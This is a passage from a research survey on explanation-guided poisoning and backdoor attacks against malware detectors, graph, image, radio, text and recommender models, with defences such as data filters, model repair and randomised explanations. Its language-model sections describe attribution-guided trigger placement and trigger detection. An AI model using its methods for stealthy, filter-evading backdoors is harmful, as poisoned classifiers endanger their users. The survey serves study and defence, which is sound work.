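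### How much the explanation adds

Severi and colleagues didn't test any trigger built without explanations, so their experiments don't support the claim in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) that SHAP gives the attack up to three times the success rate of a greedy algorithm without explanations. Severi and colleagues' only greedy algorithm uses SHAP values to choose both the features and their values. The claim may come from comparing this algorithm with their independent triggers, but those also rely on SHAP, so the comparison doesn't measure what SHAP adds. With 17 features and 1% poisoning, the best independent trigger succeeded on 44% of malware against LightGBM and the greedy one on 17%. Against EmberNN, the figures were 59% and 15%.

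Oksuz and colleagues give a formula for what an explanation adds, which they call marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures how well attack A performs, o is the model's prediction output, e is the explanation, K is what else the attacker knows, and Q is the number of queries allowed. The first term is the attack's result with the explanation, and the second is its result without it, with everything else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many studies also change the attack method when they add the explanation, making it impossible to tell which change caused the improvement.

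For poisoning, M could be the attack success rate. Both attackers would need the same data, number of poisoned samples, trigger size and method of choosing values. The attacker without released explanations must still be allowed to query the model and derive explanations, as a real attacker would. M could also be the number of queries needed to reach a given success rate, which would measure the saving described above.

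No poisoning study seems to have measured marginal leakage in this strict sense. The closest is the 2023 study by Severi and colleagues. They attacked two classifiers of botnet traffic, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, with triggers based on eight features. They chose the features with SHAP, at random, or with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own data and split by either entropy or Gini impurity. The decision trees needed no access to the target classifier. The attacker's data were 15% of the traffic from the capture period that the researchers had set aside for testing.

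Random selection occasionally found useful features but did worse overall. SHAP required many queries to the target in this setup and did no better on average than the decision trees, although it worked well in some cases, especially for telling applications apart. The entropy tree was the most successful on average against both botnet classifiers. At 1% poisoning it reached a 95% success rate, and even at 0.1% the attacks reached up to 70% against the boosted trees.

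The comparison differs slightly from the one in the formula, because the decision-tree attacker had neither explanations nor predictions from the target. That makes the result more striking, since the SHAP attacker had more information and on average gained nothing from it. But the triggers also varied in size, and larger ones tended to succeed more often, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the extra information. Also, the attacker only had to pick eight features from a few dozen traffic statistics, and SHAP might help more with the thousands of columns in EMBER.

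For malware, the nearest equivalent is Tian and colleagues' comparison of variation-ratio and SHAP triggers, which kept the poisoned samples and trigger size the same. With eight features and 30 poisoned samples, selected because they looked unlike typical goodware, the variation-ratio trigger succeeded on over 99% of malware against their EMBER network, compared with 93% and 95% for the two independent SHAP triggers and 66% for the greedy one. However, the methods differed in how they chose values as well as features.

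The Android results are mixed. With 16 features and 1,000 poisoned samples that resembled malware, the greedy trigger reached a success rate of 88% and the variation-ratio trigger 82%. The clean network had already misclassified 91% of the malware carrying the greedy trigger, so poisoning accounted for none of that trigger's success. It had misclassified none of the malware carrying the variation-ratio trigger, so the 82% was entirely due to poisoning.

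The choice of features matters, however the attacker finds them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes experiments that poisoned one network-traffic feature at a time, at rates from 0.0005% to 1%. Some features, particularly those related to timing, gave almost complete success at very low rates. But clean models were also often highly sensitive to changes in certain features, so a high success rate alone didn't show that poisoning had worked. A measurement of marginal leakage would have the same problem, because an explanation might raise the success rate simply by pointing to features that already fool the clean model. Testing for this would require subtracting the clean model's errors on the same trigger.

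## Explanation-guided poisoning of graphs, images and industrial systems

Researchers have also used explanations to poison models that classify graphs, images, radio signals, text and power-grid data, and models that recommend products. The attacker usually has an easier task than in malware detection, because most of these studies let the attacker relabel the poisoned samples. The attack success rate is often defined more loosely too, usually as the share of trigger-carrying samples that the poisoned model assigns to the attacker's class, including any that a clean model would also get wrong.

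### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies data made of nodes and links, such as molecules or citation networks. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether explanations help an attacker decide where to put a trigger in such data.

For classifying whole graphs, they used a dense pattern of links as the trigger. They inserted it into 5% of the training graphs and relabelled those graphs. The trigger covered a fifth as many nodes as the average graph has, which is about six in a molecule. They ranked the nodes with GNNExplainer, which searches for the small subgraph and set of features that leave the least uncertainty about the prediction. For classifying single nodes, they used two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, in which each node is a paper represented by a list of words marked present or absent. As the trigger,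 they marked 10% of the words as present in 15% of the training papers. They ranked the words with GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model to each paper and its neighbours.

Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) used GNNExplainer on the same citation networks in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*. They used a smaller trigger (5% of the words, in 10% of the training papers) and averaged ten runs, but didn't test random positions. The table gives the attack success rates from both studies.

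| Study | Data | Model | Most important positions | Random positions | Least important positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Molecules | GIN | 93.7% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| 2021 | Molecules | GraphSAGE | 73.6% | 79.7% | 82.2% |
| 2021 | Facebook activity | GIN | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2021 | Facebook activity | GraphSAGE | 67.2% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| 2021 | Cora | GAT | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
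| 2021 | CiteSeer | GAT | 95.3% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 2023 | Cora | GCN | 90.1% | – | 98.7% |
| 2023 | CiteSeer | GCN | 97.7% | – | 99.0% |
| 2023 | Cora | GAT | 97.9% | – | 99.9% |
| 2023 | CiteSeer | GAT | 98.5% | – | 99.9% |

Triggers in the least important positions worked better than those in the most important positions in all ten settings, but they beat randomly placed triggers by less than one percentage point on average. A random choice mostly avoids the important nodes and words, so the attacker gains little from using the explainer. The 2021 study argues that a trigger in the least important position is also harder for a defender to notice, but didn't test this with a detector.

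In the 2023 study, the largest gap between most and least important, 8.6 points, was for the GCN model on Cora. Xu, Abad and Picek examined the papers for which the attack on the most important words had failed. The poisoned model relied on the words in the trigger but still assigned each of these papers to its original class. They conclude that the model had learned to treat the same words as evidence for both the original class and the attacker's. A simpler cause may be that, if the trigger only marks words as present, it changes nothing where an important word is already in the paper.

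These results may not carry over to clean-label poisoning, which neither study tested. A relabelled paper still contains evidence for its true class, and a trigger on the most important words interferes with that evidence. The poisoned files in the malware attack really are goodware, so their features don't conflict with their label. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), by contrast, describes a graph attack that puts the trigger in each node's most important features, again ranked by GNNExplainer.

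### Images and radio signals

XSUB, an attack by Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, mainly targets image classifiers that have already finished training. The attacker obtains SHAP values for an image and for several images of another class. From the second group they pick a "golden" image, the one containing the pixel with the highest attribution, and compute

x′ = x − α · δx + β · δG

Here δx contains the K most important pixels of the original image x, and δG contains those of the golden image. Both are zero everywhere else. The weights α and β set how strongly the attacker removes the old pixels and adds the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing a single pixel succeeded 10% of the time with α = 1 and 80% with α = 100. A weight of 100 pushes the pixel's value far outside the normal range, unless the software clips it.

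To turn this into a backdoor, Vu and colleagues altered 10% of the training images in the same way and trained a new model. The attack succeeded on 75.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.6% on the clean model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 82% to 74%. On a second dataset, Imagenette, the success rate was also about five points lower than on the clean model. The attack had no target class, so any wrong label counted as a success. The backdoor experiment also didn't test randomly chosen pixels for comparison. XSUB shows that explanations can help an attacker fool a classifier that has already been trained, but not that they help with poisoning.

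In *Let's Focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest case of an explanation helping an attack. They attacked federated transfer learning, in which a server trains and then freezes the layers that extract features from images, and several clients jointly train only the final layers on their private data. A conventional trigger, such as a small square, works poorly here because the frozen layers never learned to recognise it.

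The attacker uses Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to produce a heat map of the image regions that matter for a class. The attacker covers the hottest region with a synthetic pattern, optimised to affect the model's gradients much as real images of the target class do. With three malicious clients out of ten, the attack succeeded on 91% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 32% when a pattern made the same way was placed in a fixed corner. Hiding the hottest region under noise while leaving the pattern in the corner raised the success rate only to 40%. Across four datasets, the success rate was 51 to 68 percentage points higher with the pattern on the hottest region than in the corner.

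A corner is an especially bad position because the object is rarely there, and a random position might have done better. Poisoning may also explain only part of the success. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset with only one malicious client among 100, which suggests that the pattern resembles the target class closely enough for the frozen layers to confuse the two. Testing the pattern on an unpoisoned model would show how much the poisoning adds.

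Placing the trigger at important positions probably works well here, unlike in the graph studies, because most of the model is frozen and responds only to patterns it has already learned. The trigger also has to displace the evidence for the true class. A fully retrained network can learn to detect a trigger almost anywhere.

In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) attacked models that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They divided each signal into short windows, computed a SHAP value for each window, and put the trigger in the window with the highest average SHAP value for the target class. The trigger combined a typical target-class signal with the main direction in which such signals vary. Like the greedy malware trigger, it consisted of values typical of the attacker's class, but Salmi and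 Bogucka also changed the labels.

In heavy noise, their attack succeeded on 69% of signals against a convolutional network, compared with 23% for an earlier attack that used random positions and 41% for another. With little noise, the figures were 80%, 74% and 81%. The attacks also used different trigger patterns and inserted them at different stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The researchers would have had to test their own trigger in a random window to do that.

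### Language models

*Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) uses attributions to choose where in a text to put a trigger. A small model first ranks tokens (words or parts of words) by the target model's predicted sensitivity to them. Attributions then refine this ranking, and the target model itself suggests phrases of two to four tokens that fit the chosen positions. A surrogate scores the candidates for effectiveness and fluency. The attacker inserts the best ones into training texts and pairs those texts with the output they want.

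Zhao and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, all small and old by 2026 standards. They report a success rate of 97.8%, 5.8 points above the best earlier attack, and 85.4% with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The gain could come from the better phrases as well as from the positions.

They also describe a correlation of 0.83 between explanation scores and attack success, but they calculated it by comparing their ranking of tokens with one obtained by disturbing the tokens and measuring the effect. This shows that the scores identify sensitive tokens, but not that a backdoor works better at those tokens. The graph results are a reason not to assume that it does.

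An attacker must also choose which samples to poison. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) addresses this choice for backdoors in large language models. Feature attributions don't directly identify these samples, because they score parts of an input rather than whole training examples.

### Power grids

In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, Sánchez Collado (2026) concludes that explanations make poisoning more efficient. In the poisoning experiments, the attacker adds random noise to selected features in the training data, without using a trigger. Sánchez Collado then counts how many disturbances or intrusions in clean test data the retrained model classifies as normal.

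One target was a neural network that sorts power signals with 640 features into 17 classes. Sánchez Collado chose the features to disturb with SHAP, with LIME (which fits a simple model around each input) and with LRP (which passes the output score backwards through the network). Here are the main results, with standard deviations for the errors:

| Features disturbed | Number of features | Accuracy | Disturbances called normal |
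|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.2% | 26 ± 5 |
| Random | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 ± 743 |
| Top SHAP features | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 ± 840 |
| Top LRP features | 160 | 47.8% | 189 ± 213 |
| Top LIME features | 160 | 38.9% | 141 ± 120 |
| Top features in both SHAP and LRP | 43 | 97.1% | 276 ± 372 |

SHAP caused no more of the intended errors than random selection. LRP and LIME caused far fewer but reduced overall accuracy much more, so they would suit an attacker who only wants to make the model useless. The thesis emphasises the last row, where the intended errors rose tenfold while accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. That would be a stealthy attack, but the errors varied greatly between runs, and the thesis did not test 43 random features.

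The other two targets were random forests that detect intrusions in the network traffic of electrical substations. The first missed 81 intrusions before poisoning, 97 with noise added to eight random features, and 194 with noise added to the top eight SHAP features. Sánchez Collado describes this as more than doubling the power of random poisoning. The ratio is larger if we count only the additional misses, which were 113 with SHAP-guided noise and 16 with random noise.

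However, the thesis also reports results that are hard to reconcile with this. SHAP and the forest's own importance score each selected eight features, and the two lists had eight features in common. Disturbing the features on both lists led to 190 missed intrusions, but disturbing the features on either list, which should be the same eight, led to only 83. Something besides the choice of features must have differed between these runs, and it may also have affected the comparison with random selection. The second detector missed no intrusions under any of the attacks.

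Another experiment targeted timestamps, which the explanations ranked as the first detector's most important features. An outsider could shift these in practice by broadcasting false satellite time signals. Simulated shifts in 68,303 of 84,000 samples lowered accuracy from 99.5% to between 93.3% and 97.8%. The effect was modest for such a high poisoning rate, and the experiment didn't compare timestamps with other features.

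### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's decision. Unlike an attribution, it gives the attacker an example just across the decision boundary.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) used counterfactuals to attack security classifiers. According to Nadeem and colleagues, they guided the poisoning by using counterfactuals to find the malware features that most influenced the decision. Severi and colleagues use SHAP for the same purpose. Kuppa and Le-Khac also trained surrogate models on counterfactuals, and Oksuz and colleagues report that these did better than surrogates trained on predictions alone.

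In *The Dark Side of Explanations*, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023) built a poisoning attack on recommender systems around a surrogate model. The attack uses counterfactual explanations, each of which is the smallest set of a user's past interactions whose removal would drop the recommended item from that user's list. The attacker collects these explanations from the service and trains the surrogate on them, together with some of the real interactions. They then calculate how the surrogate's internal representation of an item would have to shift for the system to recommend it more. They use this to design fake users' entire histories, which push the item's representation in that direction when the real system retrains.

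The gains over earlier attacks were small. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 943 users, the attacker controlled fake accounts equal to 5% of users and knew 80% of the training data. Against one of the two recommenders tested, the promoted items reached the top-ten lists of 0.91% of users, compared with 0.86% and 0.82% for two earlier attacks. When the attacker knew only 30% of the data, the figures were 0.35%, 0.29% and 0.23%. In both cases, the lead over the better earlier attack was less than one user.

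The rival attacks also received counterfactuals, as examples of what not to recommend, so they weren't a baseline without explanations. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that a surrogate trained with counterfactuals imitated the recommender more accurately than one trained without them. They didn't measure how much the more accurate surrogate improved the poisoning.

### Where guidance helps

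| Data | Study | Explanation | What it helps the attacker choose | Comparison without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Severi and colleagues | SHAP | Features and values | None |
| Graphs | Xu and colleagues (2021) | GNNExplainer, GraphLIME | Position | Random positions did about as well as the least important |
| Graphs | Xu and colleagues (2023) | GNNExplainer | Position | None |
| Images | Vu and colleagues | SHAP | Pixels and their new values | None for the backdoor |
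| Images | Arazzi and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Position | A fixed corner did much worse |
| Radio signals | Salmi and Bogucka | SHAP | Position | Only attacks with different triggers |
| Text | Zhao and colleagues | Token attributions | Position | Gain reported over other complete attacks |
| Power grid | Sánchez Collado | SHAP, LIME, LRP and others | Features to disturb | Random features gave mixed results |
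| Recommendations | Chen and colleagues | Counterfactuals | Fake users and their histories | Rival attacks also used counterfactuals |

Most of these attacks use an explanation to decide where to tamper and another method to decide what to put there. Only Severi and colleagues' malware attack and XSUB also use attributions to choose the new values. The malware and radio attacks need only one ranking for the whole model, whereas the graph and image attacks compute a separate explanation for each sample.

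Attributions add little when the attacker can relabel samples, the whole model retrains, and the trigger is large. In the 2021 graph study, the trigger covered 10–20% of the nodes or words, and random positions worked about as well as those chosen using attributions. Attributions seem to help most when the model can hardly adapt to a new pattern, as with the frozen image layers. The malware classifier retrains completely, but the attacker can't change the labels and may be able to alter only a few features, so the graph results don't show how much attributions help there.

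## Finding and removing the poisoned training samples

A provider can leave its explanations accurate and clean the training data instead. This can also stop an attacker who computes attributions on a surrogate model, because the poisoned samples must enter the training set however the attacker designed the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples are all labelled goodware, so the provider only has to search the data with that label.

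### Three general-purpose filters

Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their own attack. They put a 17-feature trigger into 6,000 harmless files, 1% of EMBER's training set, and ran each filter on only the 32 most important features. This assumes the defender knows that attackers prefer important features.

- Spectral signatures find the direction in which the samples vary most and score each sample by how far it lies along it. The filter removes the top 15%.
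- Density clustering looks for tight groups, because poisoned samples share their trigger values. The filter removes samples from each group with a probability that depends on how distinct the group is.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds on random features until each sample is alone. Unusual samples need few splits, and the filter removes those.

These are the results for LightGBM:

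| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned samples removed | Goodware removed | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, MinPopulation | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 41% | 29% |
| Independent, MinPopulation | Density clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 41% | 26% |
| Independent, MinPopulation | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 41% | 0.8% |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 44% | 33% |
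| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Density clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 44% | 29% |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 44% | 0.8% |
| Greedy | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17% | 21% |
| Greedy | Density clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17% | 16% |
| Greedy | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17% | 16% |

The isolation forest found every sample with an independent trigger, but it also removed just under 4% of the provider's 300,000 goodware files. Independent triggers combine values that hardly any ordinary file has, so a few random splits separate the poisoned samples from the rest. The poisoned samples' similarity to one another could have made them harder to isolate, but by default each tree is built from only 256 samples, of which about five would be poisoned.

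The greedy trigger sets the same 17 features to values that occur together in real goodware. The isolation forest removed 3.4% of these poisoned samples and 3.0% of the goodware, so it did little better than random deletion.

When Severi and colleagues ran the isolation forest on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned samples. Each split in the forest uses one randomly chosen feature. The trigger can account for up to 17 of the 32 important features but only 0.7% of the full set, so nearly all splits on the full set use features that the attacker didn't change.

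Spectral signatures removed 16% of the samples with independent triggers and 15% of the goodware, again close to chance. The method comes from image recognition, where it operates on a neural network's internal activations. In a table of raw features, the natural variety of goodware probably hides the trigger. Density clustering beat chance on the independent triggers but discarded about a third of the goodware, which also contains many dense groups.

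### Stronger triggers that pass the filters

The greedy trigger evaded the filters in this test, but it was weak. Utomo and colleagues show that an attack can be both stealthy and strong if the attacker poisons goodware that resembles malware. With randomly chosen goodware, their greedy trigger succeeded on 47% of malware in EMBER's 2018 edition and 7% in EMBER2024. With malware-like goodware, the rates rose to 87% and 72%. The table gives the results for malware-like goodware at 1% poisoning, including the share of poisoned samples that an isolation forest caught.

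| Trigger values | Attack success rate, 2018 | Caught, 2018 | Attack success rate, 2024 | Caught, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Greedy | 87% | 0% | 72% | 2.6% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 79% | 1.1% | 99% | 10% |
| 95th percentile of goodware | 94% | 6.3% | 93% | 29% |

CorrCountAbsSHAP, a new selector, looks for values that have low absolute attributions and occur together in goodware. Some of the averages are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 19 points over three runs. But Utomo and colleagues exclude malware that evades a clean model once the trigger is added, so the greedy trigger's 87% is due to poisoning.

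Utomo and colleagues put all features on a common scale before applying their spectral filter, which may explain why it did much better than the one Severi and colleagues used. Their filter removed only 2% of the data, yet caught 59–98% of the poisoned samples with MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP values. It caught less than 10% of those with CorrCountAbsSHAP or 95th-percentile values.

### Using attributions to find the trigger

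Defenders can compute attributions too. A model that has learned a backdoor treats the trigger values as strong evidence of goodware, so they should stand out in the SHAP values of the poisoned samples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, use this to identify the trigger itself:

1. Drop the features that hardly vary between samples.
2. Compute SHAP values on a surrogate model and list each sample's strongly goodware-oriented features with their values.
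3. Count how many of these feature-value pairs each two samples share, and use the counts to link the samples in a network.
4. Divide the network into communities of closely linked samples with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for this.
5. Take the pairs that hold each community together and insert them into malware. The community whose pairs make malware look most harmless to the model is the suspicious one.
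6. Score combinations of those pairs by how often they occur inside the suspicious community, divided by how often they occur outside it. Treat the highest-scoring combination as the trigger, and delete every sample that has it.

The division in the last step separates a trigger from ordinary signs of goodware. For example, a combination found in 5,900 samples in the community and 100 outside it would score 59. One found in 6,000 samples inside and 12,000 outside would score only 0.5, although it is more common in the community.

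Across two datasets and several attack strategies, *Make Data Reliable* reports removing more than 99.0% of the poisoned samples and less than 0.1% of the clean ones. The isolation forest removed far more clean samples. A greedy trigger could cause the defence to delete more clean files, because hundreds or thousands of ordinary EMBER files may share the trigger's values, but even 3,000 files would be only 1% of the goodware.

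The first step may be a weak point. Tian and colleagues' variation-ratio trigger deliberately uses features with the same value in most files, and the defender might drop some of these before the search begins. Scale is also a concern, because comparing every pair among 300,000 goodware files takes 45 billion comparisons, and security companies train on far larger collections.

Language models allow a similar search within a single text. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, score each token t as

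score(t) = (A(t) − Ā) · G(t) / Ḡ

A(t) is the attention token t receives from all tokens in the text, averaged over the model's attention heads. G(t) measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in the token's internal representation. Ā and Ḡ are the averages of A(t) and G(t) over the text. A trigger word tends to have much higher values of both than the other tokens, so its score is unusually high.

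If a text's highest score exceeds a threshold set on clean examples, the defence inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token and runs the model again. A rare trigger word such as "cf" then no longer matches what the model learned. Das and colleagues tested this on three small models, BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, and report lower attack success rates than with earlier defences. The backdoor stays in the model, so the provider has to check every input. The attacks they tested did not use attributions to place the trigger. A fluent trigger phrase of several words, like those in Zhao and colleagues' attack, might still work with a typo in one word.

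### Cleaning without trusted data

*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes Nested Training, which uses an ensemble of models trained on different parts of the data. The method works because small random changes to the features affect predictions on poisoned samples more than on clean ones. Ho and colleagues used it to remove most of the poisoned samples in a clean-label malware attack. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) object in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that the method requires a lot of computation and makes the final model less accurate.

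Their own defence doesn't need a set of files known to be clean. It ranks the features with a decision tree, keeps the top 16 for EMBER, and clusters the goodware by those features. Attackers want to add few samples, so the largest cluster is probably clean. The defender trains a model on that cluster and all the malware, measures its error on each remaining cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest error, and trains again. A model that hasn't learned the backdoor has a higher error on poisoned clusters, so they tend to be added last.

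The defender can simply stop after adding 80% of the clusters and discard the rest. A more selective version discards the clusters on which the error falls unusually sharply once the model has trained on them. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested it with LightGBM and SHAP-guided triggers on a tenth of EMBER:

| Poisoning rate | Independent triggers, before | After | Greedy trigger, before | After |
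|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59% | 6.4% | 19% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 99% | 7.0% | 49% | 1.5% |

This is the best published result for any filter against the greedy trigger. The cleaned model wrongly flagged 2.0–2.4% of harmless files. To save more of the data, the researchers also tried keeping the suspicious samples and replacing their most important features with values from clean files. False alarms fell to about 1.7%, but the attack still worked. At 1% poisoning, the greedy trigger's success rate rose from 9% to 36%.

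These figures are averages of only two runs. The researchers tested only the original attack, which poisons randomly chosen goodware, and not the stronger version, which uses malware-like files. They concede that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features to keep the poisoned samples from clustering, though this would probably make the attack less successful.

The defence was less reliable on botnet traffic. After the provider discarded the last 20% of clusters, a neural network had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of only 46–65%, compared with 86–97% for boosted trees. When the attacker used triggers generated to resemble normal traffic, 31–65% of the poisoned samples were in the 80% the provider kept.

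### Repairing a trained model

A company that buys a finished model can't filter the model's training data. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024, a different team from XRAND's) repairs the model itself, using a small set of clean files. The method needs a neural network with batch normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of their inputs during training. If the training data were poisoned, those records contain traces of the backdoor.

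The defender first trains a new network on the clean files to classify them correctly while matching the recorded means and variances. The weights with the largest gradients in this training are the most likely to support the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the original network and retrains it on the clean files, but reverses the updates to the suspect weights in every other round.

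Nguyen, Tran and colleagues tested PBP on EMBER with the greedy trigger and poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%. PBP cut the attack success rate from about 99% to 15–18%, whereas five other retraining methods left it above 99%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99.0% to 96.5%, largely because the repaired model flagged more harmless files, which is a serious drawback in a malware scanner. The defender also used clean files equal to 10% of the training set, or 60,000 files for EMBER.

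In the same experiments, the greedy trigger alone made a clean network, which had never been poisoned, misclassify almost 90% of malware. The repaired network therefore resisted the trigger much better than the clean one. Filtering can't be expected to achieve this, because even a perfect filter would only give the provider the clean network.

A repaired model may still respond to other triggers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, applied three repair methods to image classifiers. Even when the original trigger worked no better than chance, they found other patterns that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A standard method for fooling image classifiers found such patterns about as easily, so some of them may exploit ordinary weaknesses rather than a surviving backdoor. Abad and colleagues did not test PBP or malware classifiers.

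### Combining cleaning with randomised explanations

XRAND, which Nguyen, Lai and colleagues presented in 2023 as the first defence for this setting, was at most the first to alter the released explanations. Severi and colleagues had already stopped independent SHAP-guided triggers with an isolation forest in 2021, and Nested Training and *Make Data Reliable* followed in 2022. Both of the 2024 malware defences also reduced the success of the greedy trigger. No one has yet tested these newer defences against greedy triggers in malware-like goodware, or against an attacker who knows which defence the provider uses.

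A provider can both clean its data and randomise its explanations. Randomisation changes only the explanations users receive, so the provider can keep the exact SHAP values and use them to search the next batch of training data for poisoned samples.

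## How the top-ranked features of an explanation are randomised

XRAND, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, hides which features matter most by randomising the model's overall ranking of features once and then adjusting every explanation to match the altered ranking. The simplest alternative would be to add random noise to every attribution the service returns, but an attacker who can send many queries could average the noise out.

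### Why fresh noise fails

Suppose the digital signature has an average attribution of −0.5 per file and the debug section −0.3, and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each value. In a single explanation, the noise is much larger than the difference, so the signature looks more goodware-oriented only 51% of the time. If the attacker adds up the attributions over 10,000 files, the totals are about −5,000 and −3,000. The noise in each total has a standard deviation of only 500, because independent errors largely cancel. The attacker then gets the order right 99.8% of the time.

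*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the same problem in a system that Google used to collect statistics from Chrome. Suppose someone answers the same question 100 times with the two-coin method and says "yes" 75 times. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about one in 700 billion trillion. Privacy budgets show the same effect because they add up. Ten thousand explanations at ε = 0.1 have a total budget of 1,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

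Fresh noise also hurts honest users more than the attacker, because an honest user may read one explanation while the attacker adds up thousands. *HXAI* (2026), a study of private explanations for energy systems, compared SHAP values with and without locally added noise. As the privacy setting became stricter, attributions changed sign, important features became hard to see and the ranking fluctuated.

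RAPPOR randomises an answer once, stores the result and bases all later reports on it, so an attacker who asks repeatedly learns only the stored answer. It also adds fresh noise to each report so nobody can use the stored answer to track a user. A malware scanner doesn't need this second round of noise, because its identity is already known.

Nguyen and colleagues randomise the aggregated explanation, and do it only once, because the stored randomness has to apply to the model's ranking of features, which the files have in common. Storing a separate noisy explanation for each file wouldn't be enough. Repeated queries about one file would reveal nothing new, but the attacker could query 10,000 different files and average out the noise as before.

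Permanent noise works less well if the secret keeps changing slightly. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days. The true answers differ, but they are so closely related that together they reveal the age. A similar problem arises with a malware classifier, because the provider retrains it regularly and its feature ranking may shift slightly each time. If the provider draws new swaps after every retraining, the attacker gets a series of independently randomised versions of nearly the same ranking. If the provider keeps the old swaps instead, they may no longer hide the features that matter most.

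### Step 1: drawing the swaps

The provider adds up the exact SHAP values of its vetted training files and ranks the features by their totals. Nguyen and colleagues sort in descending order, so the provider must first reverse the signs to put the most goodware-oriented features at the top. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features. In the experiments, τ was 50 and k equalled the number of features in the trigger, usually 10 for LightGBM and 16 for EmberNN. With k = 10, a feature ranked 1 to 10 could swap only with one ranked 11 to 60.

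Some swaps distort the explanations more than others. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distortion with an explanation loss:

L(x) = Σ (g′(z) − f(z))² · exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²), summed over the neighbours z of x

Here x is a file, and each neighbour z is a variation of x that the explainer generates. The model's output for z is f(z), and g′(z) is the output of the linear model that the altered attributions define. The exponential gives more weight to neighbours close to x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The loss is small if the altered explanation still predicts the model's output near x.

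For each possible pair, the provider exchanges the two attributions in every file and averages the change in the loss:

ΔL(i, j) = (1/N) · Σ |L(xn) − L(xn)(i, j)|, summed over the files n = 1, …, N

L(xn)(i, j) is the loss for file n after features i and j are swapped. With k = 10 and τ = 50, there are 500 pairs. For all 600,000 labelled EMBER training files, the provider would have to recalculate the loss 300 million times, but would only need to do this once per model.

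The provider then turns the losses into weights that favour the less harmful swaps:

qj = exp(−ΔL(i, j)) / Σ exp(−ΔL(i, t)), summed over t = k + 1, …, k + τ

Feature i keeps its place with probability

pi = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

and swaps with feature j with probability

qi,j = qj · (τ − 1) / (e^β + τ − 1)

β controls how often features keep their places, and the weights set the probability of each possible partner when a feature is swapped. In an invented example with k = 1 and τ = 2, the signature is ranked first and can swap with the debug section, at a loss of 0.1, or with section entropy, at a loss of 1.2. The weights are 75% for the debug section and 25% for section entropy.

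These weights depend on how many neighbours the explainer generates, which has nothing to do with privacy. The loss is a sum over neighbours, so generating twice as many roughly doubles it. In the example, the losses become 0.2 and 2.4, and the weights shift to 90% and 10%.

The top k features draw their partners independently, so two of them can draw the same partner. With k = 10, τ = 50 and a total budget of 1, this happens in about 60% of cases. A feature can't occupy two ranks at once, but the published algorithm has no rule for this case. The provider could draw again, but the probabilities would then differ slightly from those in the formulas.

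### How often a feature keeps its place

The privacy theorem of Nguyen and colleagues puts an upper limit on β:

β ≤ εi + ln(τ − 1) + ln(min qj)

Here εi is the privacy budget for feature i, and min qj is the smallest weight among its possible partners. The total budget ε is the sum over the top k features, so an even split gives each one ε/k. If the provider sets β to its limit and m stands for the smallest weight, the keep probability simplifies to

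pi = m·e^(ε/k) / (m·e^(ε/k) + 1)

If all the swaps have the same loss, every weight is 1/τ, and

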